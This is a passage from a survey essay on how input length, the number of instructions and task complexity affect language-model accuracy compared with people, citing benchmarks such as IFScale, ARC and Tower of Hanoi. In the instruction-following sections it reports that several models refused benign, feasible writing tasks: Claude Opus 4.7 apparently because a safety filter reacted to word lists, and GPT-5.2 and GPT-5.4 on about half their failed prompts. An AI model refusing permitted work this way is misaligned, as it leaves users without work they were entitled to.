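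Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at the full input length, yet its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Reciting and solving were separate runs, so this doesn't quite prove that the model had retrieved the relevant facts when it failed to solve a problem. A model that can copy a passage on request may not retrieve it without being told to.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, and scores still fell. When they moved the facts next to the question, with the spaces in front of both, Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral 7B up to 17%. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not use those tokens. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was that the model processed the facts and the question as if they were 30,000 positions apart. Llama's score fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K, and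 from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list.

The researchers suspect that training is responsible, because it includes many more examples of related words close together than far apart. Models would also rarely encounter masked text or tens of thousands of blank spaces in training, so these drops may be a poor guide to how much scores fall with ordinary documents. The spaces hurt larger models less. GPT-4o's GSM8K score fell by 7 points and Gemini 2.0's rose by 6, and both models added the three numbers perfectly at every length.

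If the length of a prompt itself lowers scores, shortening the prompt should raise them. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy the relevant facts from a long prompt and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only what it had copied. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral scored 70.6% when it answered directly from a prompt without essays. The same procedure raised GPT-4o's score on RULER questions by up to 4 points.

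*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. It uses a version of NoLiMa in which models must also cite the sentences that support their answers. The disagreement may come from the difference in tasks. Du and colleagues kept the facts together in a place that was easy to find, so most of the remaining errors had to have causes other than retrieval, while NoLiMa hides a sentence that is difficult to recognise.

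Even a few pages of input can cause errors. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models solved 99.1% of the simplest logic problems when the median prompt length was 133 tokens, and 85.5% when it was 2,604 tokens, about four pages.

### Shakespeare before a mathematics problem

Reasoning models should be less sensitive to filler, since they can copy the relevant facts into their working, much as Mistral did. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each problem.

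| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Change in points | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −9.8 | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −6.7 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −5.7 | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −4.0 | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −2.5 | −14% |

All five models reasoned for less time after the extract, and the more a model cut its reasoning, the more points it lost. If the two were unrelated, the rankings would match exactly one time in 120. Gemini's loss is ten problems and could be chance. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Gemini's score didn't change, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

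The models didn't seem to confuse the plays with the problem. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, they found at most a brief remark that the extract was irrelevant. The model took almost as long to reach a first answer as it did without the extract, but then wrote 36% less text when checking it.

To test whether the filler caused this, they took reasoning that was nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no filler in the prompt, 26% with 128 tokens of filler and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the filler must have made the difference. Less checking probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores, because forcing the models to check again helped less when the filler was present.

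### A problem in the middle of other problems

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied length, position and type of filler separately. They put a GSM8K problem at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The filler was ordinary prose, other mathematics problems with solutions, or other problems without solutions.

Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash was given 64,000-token prompts in which one problem to solve, the target, was placed among other problems with their solutions. It got 96% right when the target was at the end and 8% when it was in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, while the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 changed by no more than 4 points. But all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding problems were given without solutions. Each score is based on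 only 50 problems, so differences of less than about 10 points mean little.

When the problem to solve was in the middle of the input, 76% of the wrong answers from the first five models tested were the correct answer to one of the other problems. The models could still do the arithmetic but had picked the wrong problem. A person given hundreds of school problems might do the same unless the tester clearly marked which one to solve. When the filler was ordinary prose, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 2 points higher with the problem in the middle than at the end, and only two of the five models lost more than 4 points at any input length.

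Length alone had very little effect on scores in this experiment. With the target at the end, every model scored between 86% and 100% at every length. Scores did fall in the Shakespeare experiment, where the problems also came at the end but were much harder. Rodionov and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated on medium and hard problems. On an easy problem, a model can skip a check and still almost always get the right answer.

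Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, made the task harder while keeping the length at about 128,000 tokens. They gave models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 a list of random words. One task was to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The best models did well on several of the basic versions, but accuracy fell sharply as the tasks got harder. In one harder version, the list also contained eight runs with a single pair out of order. In another, the model had to find every run that met a rule, instead of just one. There was only one such run, so the correct answer was the same, yet most of the models did much worse, while Claude Opus 4.6 did much better.

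A claim that a model can handle 128,000 tokens means little without a specified task. Companies could also publish more long-text scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-text benchmarks, including RULER, in the main results tables for four flagship models of 2026 and found none of them. The companies reported scores for programming and web browsing instead.

### The same puzzle on a larger grid

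None of these experiments gave people the same texts. The closest thing to a human comparison on length comes from ARC, a set of picture puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change such as removing the top and bottom shapes. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and the models receive them as rows of digits, one digit for each colour.

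In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved 366 of 400 public ARC puzzles. A few days later, the blogger anokas sorted the puzzles by the total number of squares in their example grids, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Earlier models did well on the smallest puzzles and badly on those with more than about 512 squares. o3 did well up to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles have around 1,000 squares, so a model that becomes able to handle grids of that size will score much higher, even if its reasoning has improved only a little.

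Larger puzzles might also have harder rules, so anokas checked how people did on the same puzzles. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) provided the data, from 1,729 people recruited online. About ten people tried each puzzle, with three attempts and no time limit. People's solve rates didn't fall with puzzle size as the models' did. o3 did better than the average person on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

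LeGris and colleagues measured how the size of the answer grid relates to people's success. The correlation was −0.16 on one set of 400 puzzles and −0.02 on the other, so size accounts for under 3% of the variation between puzzles in the first set and practically none in the second. With only ten people per puzzle, the solve rates are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but not enough to hide a drop like the models'. Missing data might hide a larger effect, because about a quarter of the people who worked on the second set left before finishing. If large grids drove them away, the remaining results would overstate how well people do on large grids.

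In an experiment, anokas doubled every row and column in puzzles that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini could solve. A 10-by-10 grid became 20 by 20, with the same picture and rule. The model had solved 39 of these puzzles at their original size, but it solved only 8 of the enlarged ones.

Some of those losses would have happened even at the original size, because o1-mini doesn't solve the same puzzles every time. It had solved 57 puzzles in an earlier test by the ARC team, and it solved 39 of them (68%) again. It should be at least that reliable on puzzles it has solved twice, so it would have solved at least 27 of the 39 on another try at the original size. Enlargement therefore accounts for at least about 19 of the losses.

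This is one blogger's analysis of a model from 2024, and nobody gave the enlarged puzzles to people, so the experiment doesn't measure differential sensitivity. People would probably find the enlarged puzzles just as easy. Enlargement also makes the answer four times as long. A model has to write out every digit and get the number of digits right, and o3's answers sometimes seemed to follow the right idea but left out a row. People had an editor that could copy the whole input grid or recolour an area with one click.

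People also saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, while the models read them as digits. A vertical line is obvious in a picture, but in a row-by-row list of digits, two neighbouring squares in the same column can be 60 tokens apart, and the distance grows with the width of the grid. In earlier tests, anokas and colleagues let models attempt each puzzle both row by row and column by column, which as much as doubled the models' scores. The format may therefore explain some of the drop in scores on larger grids.

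### Digits, pictures and descriptions

Models scored much worse when given the puzzles as pictures, although that would seem a fairer comparison with people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 simpler puzzles of the same kind in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. o3 solved 77.1% of them as digits and 5.6% as pictures, or 29.2% as pictures when it could run code to analyse them. People solved 73.0% as pictures, so they scored lower than o3 did with digits but much higher than it did with pictures.

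Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words. Despite the low picture scores, a substantial share of the models' rules for the pictures were the ones the puzzle's designers had intended. The models often misjudged the size of the grid and so gave a wrong answer. With digits, some correct answers came from unintended rules that used the digits as numbers, although the digits were only labels for colours.

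Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had GPT-4o describe each picture in words before trying to solve the puzzle. It described each picture separately so that the descriptions couldn't reveal the rule. Its score on a set of small ARC-style puzzles rose from 8.05% to 20.13%. The researchers also examined its original errors on 50 of these puzzles and traced 39 of 44 to misreading a picture. They point out that people would find the puzzles far harder as lists of digits, but they didn't test this. Nobody knows, therefore, how much of people's steady performance on large grids comes from being able to see them.

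The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no instructions. Each screen has up to 64 by 64 squares, and players lose points if they need more moves than people do. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, compared ways of describing the screen to a model and graded the descriptions against a 28-point answer key. A description that listed the contents square by square took about 3,500 tokens and got 3 points. One that listed the objects, their arrangement and what each might be for took about 370 tokens and got 25 points.

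These points measure how much useful information the description contains, not how well the model plays. When Banwait's system used the short description, its game score rose only from 59.4% to 63.5%, based on a single run with each description. The short description also added guesses about the purpose of objects, so the improvement can't be credited to length alone. The difference was larger in one attempt at one level. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than 200 moves without finishing when it got the screen as digits, but needed 12 to 24 when it got a picture, compared with about 10 for people.

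The best systems now score highly despite these difficulties. Banwait lists systems built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash that score about 99.9 on the public games when given unlimited time and internet access.

### People and long documents

Long inputs also cause problems for people, who get tired, skip paragraphs and forget names from earlier chapters. But people can reread, and can take longer when a task demands it. In the ARC data, people spent an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on one from the second, where the answer grids were about 70% larger and the rules apparently harder. The reasoning models in the Shakespeare experiment instead spent less effort when the input grew.

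People's scores on long documents depend on how much time they get. Pang and colleagues (2022) built the *QuALITY* reading test from articles and stories of about 5,000 tokens. People who could read the whole text answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while the best model at the time scored 55.4%. The questions were meant to be hard to answer by skimming, and the researchers checked this by giving other people only 45 seconds to search the text.

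*LongBench v2* (Bai et al., 2025) tested experts and language models on 503 multiple-choice questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. The experts had 15 minutes per question and got 53.7% right. The reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7%. At 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 4,000 words in 15 minutes, less than half of the shortest document. The experts had to search and skim, so their score is a poor measure of how well they would have understood the documents if they had read them.

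*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested models on whole novels and avoided the time limit by recruiting people who had already read the books. These readers wrote pairs of similar claims about the plot, one true and one false, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly. Human readers found this easy. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got 55.8% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing.

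In 2024, people who had read a novel had a large advantage over GPT-4o with the full text in its prompt, but experts working under time pressure had no advantage over o1-preview. The readers had spent hours or days on each book and may have discussed it with friends. GPT-4o is two and a half years old, so its score is a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do on a novel. People didn't answer the same question about both a short text and a long one in any of these tests, so the results don't show how much of anyone's difficulty came from length.

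## Number of instructions

One version of the baker's problem had four extra instructions: answer in one sentence, use fewer than ten words, spell the number out and end with the word "rolls". The reply "She has twenty-six left" follows only the first three. A marker could score it as 75% or as a failure.

Per-instruction accuracy is the share of individual instructions that a test-taker follows, which is 75% here. All-instructions accuracy is the share of responses that follow every instruction, and this response doesn't. For m prompts with n instructions each,

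per-instruction accuracy = (1 / mn) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

all-instructions accuracy = (1 / m) Σ_i Π_j s_ij

where s_ij is 1 if the response to prompt i follows instruction j and 0 if it doesn't. The second formula multiplies the results for each prompt together, so one missed instruction gives the whole response a score of 0.

### How small errors multiply

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) measured both kinds of accuracy for models from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, and added one to ten instructions from a pool of 15. Typical instructions were to use exactly two bullet points or to write at least 400 words. The tasks stayed the same as the number of instructions grew, and a program checked whether the models followed each instruction.

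| Model | Per-instruction, one instruction | Per-instruction, ten instructions | All ten followed | Prediction for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 6% |

The prediction assumes that failures are independent, so a model that follows each instruction with probability p follows all n with probability pⁿ. For GPT-4o with ten instructions, this gives 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, close to the actual 21%.

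If GPT-4o had still followed each instruction 94% of the time, its predicted accuracy on all ten would be 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Its all-instructions accuracy actually fell from 94% to 21%, partly because ten instructions give ten chances to fail, and partly because GPT-4o became less likely to follow each one. Only the second cause is an effect of load. More chances to fail would lower anyone's score, so a person who followed each instruction 95% of the time would follow all ten only about 60% of the time.

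The 54% estimate is probably too high, because the instructions were not equally difficult. When GPT-4o had only one instruction, its success rate ranged from 62% to 100% depending on the instruction. The unweighted average of the 15 rates is 90%, not 94%, so easy instructions were probably overrepresented in the single-instruction prompts. A prompt with ten of the 15 is bound to include some of the hard ones. Based on the separate rates, GPT-4o would follow all ten instructions in a random set about a third of the time even if load had no effect. By that estimate, most of the fall comes from multiplying the separate rates together, and load accounts for the remaining dozen or so percentage points.

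The number of instructions does affect how often models follow each one, though. Harada and colleagues tried to predict how often six models would follow all ten instructions in a prompt. Their predictions were off by an average of 34 points when they multiplied the success rates for each instruction given alone, but by 2 points when they used the rates for the same instructions in prompts with ten.

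Reasoning models did better than models without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning step, followed all ten instructions 19% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, did so twice as often. In its written reasoning, R1 went through the instructions one by one and planned how to follow each.

These results would have looked very different if a language model had marked the responses. By the program's count, GPT-4o followed all the instructions in 57% of responses to prompts with five instructions and 21% of responses to prompts with ten, a drop of 36 points. When GPT-4o did the marking, the figures were 82% and 66%, a drop of only 16 points. Experiments that use language models as markers therefore probably underestimate how much accuracy falls as instructions are added.

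### Hundreds of words in a business report

Ten instructions is few compared with the hundreds that some companies put in their prompts. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that gives a model up to 500 instructions. Each instruction names one word that the model must include in a business report. A program searches the report for the words and accepts only exact matches, so "accountable" doesn't count as "accountability".

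When a business report had to include 500 specified words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Accuracy fell in three ways as the number of words increased. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly all the words when there were up to about 150, then got worse and less consistent. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a steady rate over the whole range. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply at the start and levelled off at 7% to 15%. Some of the words that these weaker models still included may be ones that a business report would have contained anyway.

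The order of the list mattered mainly in the middle of the range. With few words, models missed about as many from the last third of the list as from the first. At 150 to 200 words they missed noticeably more from the last third, and beyond 300 the difference shrank again. A model that drops some instructions seems more likely to follow the early ones, while one that drops most of them does so throughout the list. In long lists, most errors were missing words rather than altered ones.

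A model could get a perfect score by printing the list, so Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked for a new response when a report was only a list or when o4-mini judged it incoherent. This rule makes the task harder than remembering words. With 500 words on the list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became less coherent. Almost all the other models' reports stayed about as coherent as with shorter lists.

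These limits were out of date within a year. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the experiment in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). In May 2026, it first retested three of the original models and got similar results. The newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize made a list of 10,000.

- GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000.
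- Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Beyond that, it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. It often refused to answer at all, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide".
- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

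Some of these failures have little to do with keeping track of instructions. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and replied that it couldn't fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent report. Arize ran GPT-5.5 only 92 times in total, so the exact number of instructions at which it starts to fail is uncertain, but the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer and may be able to follow longer lists.

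### Seven instructions of different kinds

GPT-5.5 does much worse when the instructions are more varied. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to 12 instructions, drawn from 36 types. In one prompt, the model has to write a short essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and doesn't use the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters. A program checks whether the model followed each instruction.

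GPT-5.5 did best, but its all-instructions accuracy fell below 50% at seven instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below 50% at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer.

Some models did worse partly because they used up their token allowance. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva let it write up to 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096. With a larger token allowance, the number of instructions DeepSeek V4 Pro could follow rose from three to five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also refused to answer about half of the prompts they failed, although it was possible to follow the instructions in those prompts. These models' lower limits in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of how many instructions they can follow.

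With eight instructions, the models averaged about 41% per-instruction accuracy and 5.7% all-instructions accuracy. If every model had followed each instruction 41% of the time and failures were independent, they would have followed all eight in less than 0.1% of responses. The 5.7% is higher probably because a few strong models produced most of the successes. An average over such different models can't show whether failures are independent.

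Vasileva tested independence better by correlating failures on pairs of instructions within each model. The correlation averaged only 0.07, where 0 means that the failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. It was about 0.5 for some pairs that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every instruction that depends on that number.

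Three methods of raising the limits had modest results. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and correct its own response raised GPT-5.5's limit from seven instructions to eight. Giving a model five attempts and keeping the best one raised Claude Opus 4.6's limit from three to five. But the gain from five attempts was only about two-fifths of what it would have been if the attempts were independent, because models tended to fail the same prompts every time.

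*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested longer lists of 10 to 160 rules for a short essay. Every list included the same five rules, which set the number of words and paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a particular word. The table shows how often three of the five models followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
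|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

Without an effect of load, doubling the list would only double the number of chances to fail, and the new accuracy would be the square of the old one. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy would then have fallen from 93.8% at 10 rules to 88% at 20, but it fell to 75%. From there it would have fallen to 56% at 40 rules, but it fell to 24%. The added rules were mostly easier than the five fixed ones, which should have made the drops smaller than predicted.

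Changing the layout of the rules or their place in the prompt did not prevent this collapse. Eliav tested the rules both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-instruction accuracy by 6.6 points but lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

### Why the limits differ so much

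GPT-5.5 can include 500 specified words in a report, but more than half the time it fails to follow all seven instructions when they are varied. Some differences between experiments come from the choice of measure. With 5,000 words, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 99%, but it missed about 50 words, so its all-instructions accuracy would have been practically zero. The choice of measure doesn't explain the result with 500 words, because GPT-5.5 missed none of them.

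The kind of instruction matters more. A writer can meet an instruction to include a word by putting it anywhere in the text and leaving it there, but the number of paragraphs depends on the whole text. In Vasileva's experiment, models avoided a banned word 98% of the time when that was the only instruction and 90% of the time on average over all the prompts. For an exact number of paragraphs, the rates were 100% and 40%. Accuracy fell about twice as fast for instructions about structure as for instructions about words.

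Instructions for the same text can also conflict. A ten-word limit and a request to explain every step are each easy to follow alone but harder together, though a skilled writer might manage both. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, scored how much the instructions in a prompt conflicted. The conflict grew as they added instructions, up to ten, and helped explain why models followed fewer of them.

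In a second experiment by Harada and colleagues, models wrote short computer programs and had to follow up to six style rules. One rule, for example, limited every line to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's compliance fell from 99% to 20%. The rules don't contradict each other, since GPT-4o followed all six in 68% of its programs.

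A conflict between just two rules would produce almost the same results as losing track of the instructions as the list grew, which is what Claude appears to have done. Suppose Claude never followed one particular pair of rules together but followed everything else perfectly. If each rule is equally likely to appear, a prompt with k of the six rules contains that pair with probability k(k − 1)/30.

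| Number of rules | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed all | 84% | 67% | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| Prediction from one clashing pair | 93% | 80% | 60% | 33% | 0% |

Claude's results are a little lower than the prediction, as expected if it also occasionally broke the other rules. One of the clashing rules is almost certainly the limit on line length. The other may be the rule that the file must include the notice of the MIT License, a standard software licence. The notice contains long sentences, and any line over 79 characters breaks the limit. Harada and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, Claude could have followed six rules, or perhaps many more, without the licence rule. The programs worked about as well with six rules as with one.

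Vasileva found little evidence of clashes between particular instructions, but the method excluded most clashes by using a program to reject any set of instructions it classified as incompatible. At 12 instructions, the program rejected about 98% of the random sets, so the instructions in the remaining sets were unusually easy to combine.

### A cleaner way to count instructions

If adding an instruction also makes the existing ones harder, the number of instructions isn't a good measure of load. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) lists nine conditions a test should meet before anyone treats its result as the number of instructions a model can handle.

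| Condition | What it requires | How a test can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic instructions | Each instruction has one part, which the response gets right or wrong | One comma anywhere breaks "use no commas" |
| Independence | Each instruction governs its own part of the answer | A word limit affects every other instruction |
| Equal difficulty | Any instruction could replace any other | GPT-4o's success rates ran from 62% to 100% |
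| Computable answer | A program can work out the correct response | A model has to judge the style |
| No outside factors | The task needs no knowledge or interpretation | The writer has to fit a technical term into a report |
| Known position | The tester records where in the list and the answer each error occurs | A required word counts wherever it appears |
| Wide range | Accuracy goes from nearly perfect to very low | New models include all 500 words |
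| Repeatability | New random tasks give the same result | A different mix of instructions changes the score |
| Fresh tasks | The model can't have seen the answers in training | The prompts have been public since 2023 |

Independence is the most important of these and the hardest to combine with a realistic task. Instructions are independent if following one never changes what the model has to do to follow another, even if errors on them are statistically related.

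Kutomanov's own test meets this condition by using random words instead of meaningful text. The prompt contains these words and a list of replacement rules. If one rule is to replace "reign" with "steal", then "reign cab reign luck" becomes "steal cab steal luck". The replacement words never appear in the original text, so no rule can affect another. A program compares the response with the correct text word by word.

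GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was tested on 642,430 replacements in 2,958 prompts, which contained between one and 256 rules for replacing words. It could follow about 37 or 38 rules and still get 95% of the replacements right, or 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

The 95% applies to individual replacements. If a text contained 38 words to replace, each appearing once, and errors were independent, the whole text would be right about 14% of the time (0.95³⁸). A test that required a perfect response would therefore give a much lower limit for the same model and rules.

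Each doubling of the number of rules lowered GPT-4o mini's log-odds of a correct replacement by only 0.43, with the other features of the task held fixed. If the model got 99% of replacements right with one rule, it would get about 83% right with 128. The first eight rules in the list were about equally easy to apply, while the 65th to 128th were harder, by about one unit of log-odds. With 256 rules, the model lost the structure of the text altogether on all nine prompts.

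How often the model had to apply the rules mattered much more. With eight rules, it got about half of the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, and almost all of them right when the text was longer and had 64 different words. The capacity of "37 rules" holds only for one model doing one task, and even in that task it halves when the model has to replace every word.

Real prompts are very different from this test. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for AI agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about 11.9 separate requirements. They included conditions such as "if the user asks for X, do Y" and descriptions of tools. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. The requirements overlap and differ in difficulty, and some need a model to judge whether the response meets them. The result is useful to people building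 agents, but the average number of requirements is little help in explaining why the models failed.

### Comparisons with people

None of these experiments includes human scores on the same lists, so we can't tell from them whether adding instructions affects models more than people. Vasileva compares the results with research on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven units in short-term memory. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later evidence and estimated about four, with a range of three to five. Vasileva points out that models stop being reliable at five or six instructions, but doesn't claim that the two limits have the same cause.

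The similarity is probably a coincidence. Vasileva's limit is the number of instructions at which a model follows all of them less than half the time. If failures are independent, a model that follows each instruction 90% of the time reaches that limit at seven instructions, and one that follows each 99% of the time reaches it at 69. The limit therefore depends on how reliably a model follows each instruction, and can exist even if the model's memory doesn't hold a fixed number of items. Using a threshold of 80% instead of 50% would also change the limit. Kutomanov notes that Miller himself saw the number seven as more of a coincidence, and was more interested in how people remember more by grouping items.

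The tasks also differ, because a person in a memory experiment has to recall items no longer in view, while a model's instructions remain in the prompt while it writes. Kutomanov describes a closer parallel, an experiment in which ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) took a standard test of human working memory called n-back. The test-taker goes through a series of items and says whether each matches the one n steps earlier. The model's limit was very similar to the human one, but the test went only up to three steps and involved a single instruction.

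Someone who hears ten instructions once and then writes a blog post has to remember the tenth while carrying out the first, and may forget some before they start. With a written list, they don't need to remember anything for long, because they can write a draft, check it against each instruction and correct whatever is wrong. Even if the post had to include 500 specific words, they could tick each one off. This would be tedious and they would make some mistakes, but they wouldn't be limited by how many items they can hold in short-term memory, which Miller put at about seven and Cowan at about four.

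A model without reasoning falls somewhere between these two people. It can refer to the list as it writes, but it can't go back to fix an earlier sentence, much like a person typing without a delete key. A reasoning model can draft the post and check it before answering, which makes it more like the person with time to revise. Either model would have an unfair advantage over a person who heard the instructions once, and a person who can revise would have an unfair advantage over a model that can't.

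Models don't always use the instructions in their prompt. Kutomanov cites an experiment with long conversations in which users gave instructions at different points. Repeating all the instructions at the end raised the share that the models followed by 22 points on average. The instructions were already in the prompt, so the models must have had trouble finding or using them. People who can scroll back through a conversation may have the same problem, because they have to notice that an earlier instruction still applies.

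A fair comparison would give people and models the same written lists of instructions, similar chances to revise and the same marking program. It should also use per-instruction accuracy, because all-instructions accuracy falls for everyone as the list grows. In the writing tasks of Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o's per-instruction accuracy was 9 percentage points lower with ten instructions than with one, a change of −1.02 in log-odds. Some of this drop comes from the harder mix of instructions in the longer lists, which would lower people's scores too.

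## Complexity of the task itself

Each new instruction adds a requirement for the test-taker. A task can also become more complex when the same requirement takes more work to meet. When the baker gives away half of her remaining rolls and bakes two more trays, the answer is still one number, but finding it takes five arithmetic steps instead of two.

### Complexity and difficulty

Researchers can measure a task's complexity before anyone takes the test. The simplest measure is the number of steps in the shortest solution. Another is the depth of nesting, which is the number of layers of smaller problems inside the main one. A third is the number of interacting rules, which matters in puzzles like Sudoku, where every digit has to fit its row, column and block. A fourth is the size of the search, which is the number of arrangements a solver might have to consider.

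Difficulty is how often test-takers fail, so it can only be measured from scores and depends on who takes the test. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes many steps, which makes it difficult for a person without paper but not for a calculator. If researchers call a question complex because models get it wrong, they can't then use its complexity to explain the wrong answers.

Much of the research on complexity uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the solver moves the top seven out of the way, moves the largest and puts the seven back on top. Moving those seven requires first moving six, and so on, so each extra disk adds a layer of nesting. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves and has 3ⁿ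 possible arrangements.

In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 243 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 6,561 |
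| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | 15 | 140 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | 128, including forbidden ones |

By both measures, River Crossing with three pairs is less complex than Tower of Hanoi with five disks. But in the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Hanoi puzzle almost every time and failed the River Crossing one. They suspect that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. In the reply *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) points out that a simple rule gives every next move in Tower of Hanoi, however many moves there are. River Crossing has no obvious rule like this, and a solver may have to try several crossings and undo some of them.

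### Letter puzzles with added twists

Lewis and Mitchell tested people and models with their letter puzzles, in which a b c d changes to a b c e and the solver changes another string in the same way. The puzzles had four levels of complexity, from no twists to three. With these twists, which they call generalizations, the second string might be longer, run backwards, double each letter, use numbers, skip letters or have an x after every letter. With three twists, the solver might have to apply the change from a b c to a b d to the string l l x k k x j j x i i x.

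| Added twists | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Change in points, none to three | −49.4 | −32.8 | −27.2 | −25.7 |
| Change in log-odds | −2.17 | −1.61 | −1.85 | −1.23 |

People scored higher than every model at every level, but their scores fell more as the puzzles became more complex. GPT-4's differential sensitivity is +23.7 points, or +0.94 in log-odds.

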